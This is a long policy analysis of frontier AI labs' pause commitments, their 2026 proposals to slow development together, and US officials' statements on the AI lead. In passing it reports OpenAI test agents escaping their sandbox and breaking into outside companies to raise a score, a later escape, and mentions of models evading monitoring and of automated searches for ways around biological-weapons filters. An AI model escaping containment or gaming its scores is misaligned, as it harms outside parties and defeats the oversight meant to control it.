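Meta's February 2025 framework made the plainest commitment, to stop developing a model if it reached the critical risk level and Meta could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the commitment would no longer apply if a rival had already released something equally dangerous. xAI's August 2025 framework set test-score limits for releasing models, such as how often they answered forbidden questions, but did not commit the company to stop training.

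Anthropic's policy had a similar exception before its 2026 rewrite. A footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. So the frameworks of at least four leading American labs already had exceptions that depended on a rival's conduct. These exceptions all rest on the idea that a lab adds little danger if someone else has already created it.

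### How Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. That day it also gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos, though nothing public links the two decisions. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the strict limits on catastrophic risk in the second group. Anthropic now says of these limits, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

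Anthropic's main reason for easing its commitment to pause was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful lab stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

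Gan's race model supports part of this reasoning, since one lab slowing down alone reduced the danger, but much less than all three did together. The conclusion that a lone pause could make the world less safe therefore also depends on Anthropic's assumption that its influence and research outweigh the danger it creates, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice.

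According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a commitment. He asked why any other lab should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post explaining the change, conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and that he should hold the company to it.

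### A promise to spend a lead

Anthropic still promises, in an appendix to its new policy, to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a model covered by the promise, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It promises to delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic then promises to match their precautions and to delay until it has done so.

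Anthropic's promise about being ahead makes the argument for leads into company policy. It commits the company to use its lead for safety, but only while the lead lasts. A lead over China would do little by itself, because the clause counts all competitors, and Anthropic's nearest ones are American. If OpenAI were a month behind, Anthropic would not have to delay even if every Chinese lab were two years behind. Labs can also hide their newest models, so Anthropic could rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was close.

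The other promise is just as hard to trigger. It applies only if there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are careful, so one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it.

If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must explicitly approve the decision. This requirement makes the company's leaders accountable for the decision but does not prevent them from going ahead.

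### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

On 10 November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which Mythos Preview had fallen short of in April. The old policy would have mattered most at this kind of threshold.

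Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said in a safety report that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Whether the threshold had been met had been a close call for months. METR, which had seen the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated in a review that the company's figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It thought the threshold might plausibly have been crossed by mid-July, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not been.

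The 2025 policy had a similar threshold, which would have required Anthropic to put adequate safeguards in place or stop. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to log and monitor all critical AI development, run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment and publish the results for outside review. It would have to halt only if it also had a significant lead or all its competitors were careful. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

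Twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced the six-week delay to training. He presented it as voluntary, so it does not count as a promise kept, but it shows that a company can drop a duty to pause and still choose to slow down. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, and that it is moving more than 100 people from building models to safety work. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

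Amodei wrote in a footnote to his essay, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. He also wrote in the essay that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the broadest promise any of the labs' leaders has made recently, but it includes no test or date and leaves the judgment to the company.

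### Has a written promise ever stopped a lab?

No lab is publicly known to have stopped training or deployment because a published commitment required it.

| Promise | Trigger | Trigger met? | Did a lab stop because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful rival close to AGI | OpenAI has never declared it | No |
| Open letter, 2023 | None; labs should pause at once | No lab agreed to it | No |
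| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk above a company's own limit despite safeguards | No company has declared it | No |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Dangerous capability without matching safeguards | Possible danger with Opus 4, but safeguards were running | No |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | A highly capable model, and either a clear lead or careful competitors | Research threshold met by forecast; no announcement that the rest applies | No; the November delay was voluntary |
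| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High or Critical capability without safeguards | High capability in 2025, with safeguards at release | None known |
| Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's frameworks | Each company's own danger levels or test scores | None has announced that its safeguards fell short | None known |

The labs can reasonably argue that a pause was never due because their safeguards were ready in time. On this view, a good promise should rarely lead to a pause, since fear of having to stop makes a company finish its safety work early. Anthropic describes this pressure as one of its policy's past successes. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company also met a published safety goal almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters.

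The defence is plausible for Opus 4, but to confirm it, outsiders would need to know when tests first suggested that the model might be dangerous, when each safeguard was finished, and which launch date Anthropic had planned before it knew either. If the safeguards were ready weeks before the planned date, the promise worked without delaying the launch. If Anthropic relaxed the standard to keep that date, the promise was weaker than it looked.

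Outsiders would also need to test the safeguards and see the models a lab uses internally, since a duty to pause training can apply long before a release. Embedded evaluators could do some of this. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly annual outside review, but it checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the safeguards were good enough. METR's work on the August report went further, because its staff could compare the public version with the private one, and concluded that the public version understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

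## The labs' 2026 proposals to slow down together

When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, it argued that a careful lab would achieve little by stopping alone. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for limits that would bind every leading lab. The two companies had more to lose from a slowdown than almost anyone, so their conduct in 2026 is the most direct test so far of whether those with a lead would use it to slow down.

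### The employees' letter

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Altman said it had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

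On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller labs (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter.

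The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask any lab to start slowing down, so an executive could sign without committing their lab to any delay.

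The letter may still have made a slowdown easier. Fudenberg and Koh found that mistrust between rivals can keep a race going, and after July every lab had public evidence that senior people at its competitors at least wanted the option of slowing down.

### Amodei's three steps

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, later resigned. On 12 September the company's chief executive went further than the letter had, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves AI models (Amodei, 2026). In January he had accepted only "a slight moderation".

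He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. OpenAI's July incident had also alarmed him, and he wrote that every frontier company, including his own, should act as if the incident had happened to it. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

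Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he compared studying them for alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so extra time would now be useful.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

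1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside testers, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
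3. **Global coordination.** The US and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, which do not themselves slow development. They could make a slowdown possible by letting outsiders confirm that it is happening, and Fudenberg and Koh had suggested them for much the same reason.

An early outside review showed how hard this will be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind them to keep out information that might help other developers. METR's staff saw the evidence, but Anthropic's rivals would have to trust METR's judgement. That is better than trusting Anthropic, but a lab deciding whether to give up months of progress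 might want more assurance.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with Amodei within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, disagreed, and officials in Washington called Amodei's warning a hoax. Musk's support in particular is weak evidence of what he would do, since he announced xAI within months of signing the 2023 letter that asked for a pause.

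### Whether pacing would cost the US its lead

Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The commercial part of this claim is plausible, because if every American lab slowed by the same amount, none would fall behind the others.

The national half is harder to defend. Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. According to Parekh, Amodei wrote in November that American labs were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If China kept its present pace, a one-year American delay would use up that lead, and a two-year delay would put China well ahead.

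His plan therefore works only if Chinese progress slows as well. In the sequel to his essay, Amodei supported both talks with China and "holding the line on export controls". He backed three chip bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and argued that the US had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that export controls protect a substantial American lead in computing power, and that the main task is to avoid squandering it.

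Slower American progress might also slow China directly. *America First*, an essay on a Chinese company's open model, suggests that pacing among American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere, because their developers learn from American work. The essay's author calls this speculation, and tilmanr and Schaeffer make a similar argument. Even the 12-month pause in Gan's main case would cover only the shorter of the delays Amodei wanted.

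*America First* also suggests that labs could make new capabilities public more slowly. Doing so would protect the lead, but it would do little about the danger Amodei emphasises, which is AI helping to build its successors inside the lab.

### Legislation and Anthropic's voluntary steps

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, moved from a general plan to an outline for a federal law. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic had also begun to follow parts of it voluntarily, and Parekh describes both:

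| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training | Allowed outside reviews |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff with employee-like access | Begun working with them |
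| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models |

Amodei wanted this law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. He described the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

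Anthropic's 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. If a new model makes research 50 percent faster than its predecessor did, a lab that waits 14 days to use it gives up seven days' work at the old pace, and a lab that waits 60 to 90 days gives up 30 to 45. Safety and security researchers can use the model during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow.

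In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer absurdly small. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when he needed to stop. After reading Amodei's second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that once self-improvement took off, AI would need six more generations of models to reach its most dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each would add up to only 12 weeks.

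Häggström's arithmetic is sound, but the 14-day wait is only one of the steps, and moving staff may matter more. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the technical employees moving to safety projects come from the teams that make models more capable. According to Parekh, they include several of the most senior leaders of that work, and dozens of others had moved before them. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

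### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Earlier in 2026, Altman and Pachocki had called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

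The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman reasoned that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose that control by building it. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

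They suggested perplexity as the metric, which Pachocki (2026) had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

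Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its loss would be about 1.39 and its perplexity 4, so on average it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Labs measure perplexity after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, when they reward the model for good answers.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure while many other tests have become obsolete. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought it a much better basis for a limit than computing power, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation.

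On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave three objections to relying on it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure does not reflect reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's own models, using the loss curve that Pachocki had published and a combined score for general ability. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and Lorica report the results:

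| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also thought a lab could cheat with almost no downside, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.

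His remaining objection is that labs unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Labs could also use the wait to find better training methods, so progress might jump when the limit was lifted.

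To set a common limit, the labs would also have to agree on a shared test. According to Faisal (2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), each lab measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

Pachocki had suggested limits based on loss and other measurements, so Kaplan's objections to using loss alone do not count against his proposal. Kaplan wants to add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions would make the limits harder to get around, so he does not seem to be trying to escape them. The two companies now disagree mostly about measurement, but neither has proposed a specific number.

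### Whether any lab slowed down

Most of these proposals called for action by governments or the whole industry, and the labs' own sacrifices were smaller. OpenAI paused model training after the July incident, and in September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after another agent escaped. Altman and Brockman said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though that phrase doesn't indicate its size. Anthropic delayed one training run, moved staff and held back new releases.

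These steps do reduce effort, but it is hard to find evidence that any lab's overall rate of progress fell in 2026. Amodei said progress had been much faster since the summer. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published continue to improve, and Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, according to Lorica. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November, which gives it more money for computing power.

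It may be too early for the latest delay to appear in any measure, because customers would not have used a model that began pretraining in November until some time in 2027. Better evidence would come from inside the labs, such as how much computing power each one devotes each month to making models more capable. Embedded evaluators could report that figure without revealing how the labs use the computing power.

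### Antitrust law, investors and rivals

Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic not to train stronger models might break it. A safety motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

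Antitrust law still allows companies to lobby together for a law that binds them all, which is roughly what the labs have done. Each lab may also adopt its own limits. Kaplan described Pachocki's plan as one in which labs would act "individually", which is probably safer legally but leaves each lab free to drop its limit later. Congress could remove the problem by writing the limits into law. Because antitrust law doesn't prevent a lab from slowing down alone, it explains the lack of an agreement better than the lack of a slowdown.

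Investors are a second constraint, though so far a weaker one than many expected. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei had called for a slowdown nearly ten weeks earlier, so buyers knew his views. The shares briefly fell below their initial price of $83 but rose to $98.85 on the morning he announced the training delay.

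Investors may have liked the company's caution, or they may have thought six weeks would make little difference to its profits. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a longer slowdown. A company that promised growth to investors who bought $81 billion of its shares would find it much harder to halve its rate of progress for two years.

The labs emphasise the fear of being the only one to stop. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off holding back but each gains by going ahead. OpenAI argues that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. The fear is reasonable, but it did not prevent OpenAI's pause in September or Anthropic's in November. A lab can evidently stop for some weeks without an agreement, at least when its rivals have recently done something similar.

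The exchange of loss curves followed the same pattern. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's, writing that he was "responding in kind". The exchange made the companies less secretive but did not slow their work. Each company's openness reduced the competitive disadvantage the other faced from being open. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also tended to copy what their rivals had just done.

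### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, is among the critics who doubt that AI companies should set the pace. A company that decides what pace is safe is also deciding how much profit to give up. Anthropic can end its experiments whenever it likes, and so far every proposed measure of danger has come from a company it would restrict.

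The labs reply that they are asking governments to take over the decision. Under Amodei's outline, public agencies or the testers they license could stop a company from training a model even for its own use. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The proposed law would also exempt smaller companies, which partly answers Trent's complaint that Anthropic wants rules to protect the leading companies.

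Mowshowitz worries instead that Anthropic, which hopes to lead by example, must also race toward superintelligence to stay in front, and that rivals copy the racing too. Regulation of this kind would not remove that problem. He also thinks the safety standards Anthropic would spread this way are still badly inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says Anthropic has tried, imperfectly, to manage the tension. Until a law exists, the companies decide whether to slow down. Anthropic must decide again in January whether to begin the delayed training run or postpone it further.

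## What US officials say the lead is for

The labs want the government to help set the pace of frontier AI. How it would do so depends partly on what officials think a lead is for. People who support export controls for safety reasons see the lead as extra time that could be used to make AI safer. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has mostly described the lead as something to keep and extend.

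### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's approach on 11 February 2025, at an AI summit that France and India hosted in Paris (Factba.se, *Remarks*, 2025). He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which was the theme of the first summit in the series, in Britain in 2023.

Vance said "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He called the US the leader in AI and said the administration planned "to keep it that way" by making sure that companies built the most powerful systems in America with American chips and by keeping the technology from hostile governments. He did not say how large the lead was or mention any use for it besides staying ahead.

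Near the end, Vance added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters" and should be on the opportunity. So he accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate, but he did not name any or say when one might take priority.

He also told a story about holding a sword that had belonged to Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said weapons like it are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He argued that if countries held themselves back on AI, they would put at risk what Lafayette and the American founders had begun.

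The sword comparison helps explain why officials and safety researchers can both call AI dangerous and want opposite things. If the danger lies in who holds the weapon, the lead protects the country, and each month given up makes it less safe. But who builds the weapon first matters much less if nobody can control it, and a month of careful work may then be worth a month of lead. An official who thinks only about who holds the weapon could take AI very seriously and never see a reason to slow down.

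### The Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published its main statement of AI policy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who advised Trump on science, AI and national security, signed the introduction. They write that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and that the US and its allies must win this race "just like we won the space race".

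The space race is an odd comparison for this purpose because it had a clear end point. American astronauts first landed on the Moon in 1969 and last landed there in 1972. A country in that kind of race can slow down if it has time to spare, like the leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, who gains nothing by winning early. But there is no end point for a country that wants to *maintain* dominance. Trump's wording is closer to the model by Fudenberg and Koh, where the lead is valuable in itself and a bigger one can make the leader less willing to slow down.

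In *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration names one use for the lead. It calls for the US to "leverage this advantage into an enduring global alliance" by getting other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards. This depends on speed, since American companies have to win those customers before Chinese companies can offer something as good.

The plan also covers safety. Its introduction calls for "constant vigilance" against theft, misuse and unforeseen risks, and later parts deal with testing and biosecurity. According to one passage, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the people who build language models often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. Officials therefore wanted more research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on ways to control AI.

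The officials' reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and that breakthroughs would let the US use AI more fully there. Fudenberg and Koh found that such research could still make pacing easier, but the officials did not ask developers to wait for the results.

### What the Biden administration said

The Biden administration paired safety with leadership. President Biden's main order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, was about its "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use". A year later he signed a national security memorandum whose title included both advancing American leadership in AI and fostering its safety. Axios (2025) contrasted the Action Plan with the "Biden-era focus on safety", and Trump's officials welcomed the contrast, writing that Biden's order had foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime" and that Trump had rescinded his predecessor's "dangerous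 actions" on day one.

Biden's officials still talked about a race. In September 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was no longer enough for the US to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and that it had to keep as large a lead as possible. The administration announced broad export controls on chips the next month. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI, and he called for safeguards in the same passage.

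Both parties therefore want to stay ahead, and the export controls began as part of that effort. The parties differed over how much safety work to do along the way. Biden paired leadership with safety, but a government can promise both as long as safety requires little delay. Alexander estimated that the rules under debate in 2025 would slow the US by a few days. A president who had to choose between a six-month delay and a six-month lead would face a much harder decision, and Biden's words don't show which he would have chosen.

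### Statements in 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took a leading part in talks with China, spoke about the US lead in AI several times in 2026. In an interview during Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he said it was "of utmost importance" for the US to stay ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said the two countries would work out how to keep the best models away from criminals and terrorists, but that he did not want to stifle innovation. *Bessent* (2026), a blog post about the same interview, quotes him saying that the US could have these talks "because we are in the lead".

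Bessent's remark comes closest to giving the lead a safety purpose. He meant that China was willing to talk because it was behind. Using the lead this way does not involve slowing down, and if Bessent is right, slowing down would be a mistake, because a smaller lead would give China less reason to talk. Gan's model supports him only up to a point, since too large a lead can make the rival less willing to agree.

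Bessent's language then grew stronger. In June he said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*).

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development, a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump said the US was ahead of China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed unnamed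 "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks.

On the flight home, Trump told reporters, "we're leading by a lot" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). The next day he posted that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In a later post he called fears that AI would take over the world a "HOAX" and promised that the US would keep leading (Axios, quoted in Corky, *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI*, 2026).

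These remarks are the clearest evidence against the idea that a large lead makes a government more willing to slow down. Trump believed the lead was large, and when the reporter asked about slowing down, he described it as something to protect. But he also thought the warnings were a hoax, so he had no reason to give up any of a ten-year lead. His answer does not show what he would do if he came to believe the warnings.

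Vance took a different position that day. He told reporters that there were "obviously risks to AI" and that the administration was "concerned" and wanted to "regulate smartly". But he found it strange that the leading companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

He had raised the same suspicion in Paris, where he said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Vance is objecting to who proposes the rules, so he could in principle drop the objection if the same proposal came from someone with nothing to gain, or if the rules plainly burdened the largest companies more than their smaller rivals. Only frontier companies can offer to give up a lab lead, and for now Vance distrusts their offer because of their position.

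### The summits with Xi

Trump's public position on limits shifted during the autumn. On 24 September, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, he said of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs, which suggests that Xi did not agree.

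Meanwhile, officials were doing more than Trump's words suggested. The US and China had just held their first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a safety channel and to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

On 10 November Bessent said that in the dialogue the two sides would warn each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him on the need to reconcile "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". The dialogue included no commitment to slow development,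 according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but without discussing how to define it. Just before the meeting, the US tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Amodei had also recommended combining talks with China and firm export controls, but he wanted the American companies to slow down as well.

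### How much the words are worth

Each of these officials had an audience in mind. Vance was pressing European governments to loosen their rules on American technology companies. Trump was speaking seven weeks before the midterm elections, when many towns were trying to block data centres, and in one post he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Bessent was about to bargain with China.

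An administration that intended to use part of its lead to slow down would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. If China knew that American labs planned to stop for six months, it would know how long it had to catch up and would have no need to offer anything in return for the pause. The lack of an announcement is therefore only weak evidence that nobody in government would consider a slowdown.

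Leaders also change their minds. President Kennedy ruled out another halt to nuclear tests without inspections, then offered one 15 months later. In September 1963 he proposed at the United Nations that the US and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, though he had made beating the Soviets there a national goal. Trump went from leaving AI "exactly where it is" to "minimum guardrails" in eight weeks. Policy can also move away from caution, as when Trump cancelled Biden's order, so a promise of caution from this president might not last beyond the next election.

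The statements are better evidence of what officials believe is at stake. Gan's model and RAND's crisis games both suggest that people hurry more when they think coming first is decisive, and Bessent's "nothing else would matter" describes it as that important. He may have been exaggerating for his audience, but his remarks in May, June and September are consistent.

A statement in favour of the premise would need to connect the lead with a delay. For example, a president or a senior adviser might say that the US was eight months ahead and would accept four to make a dangerous system safe. It would be stronger evidence if the official named the danger that would trigger the delay, did not make it depend on China slowing too, and said so to an audience likely to object, such as investors or the military. None of the statements described here does this, though some contain part of it:

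| Speaker | What they said about the lead | What they said about slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Vance, February 2025 | The US plans to keep it | Warned against countries holding themselves back |
| Bessent, May 2026 | It brings China to the table | Did not want to stifle innovation |
| Trump, September 2026 | "We're leading by a lot" | Wanted to stay ahead instead |
| Hakeem Jeffries, September 2026 | Nothing in the remarks that ABC News reports | Congress should act "so that we can slow down" |

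Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, is the only one of the four who asked for slower development. He said it was needed to protect Americans and pointed out that the companies' own chief executives had called for it. But his party was then in the minority, and he did not say how much of the lead over China he would give up.

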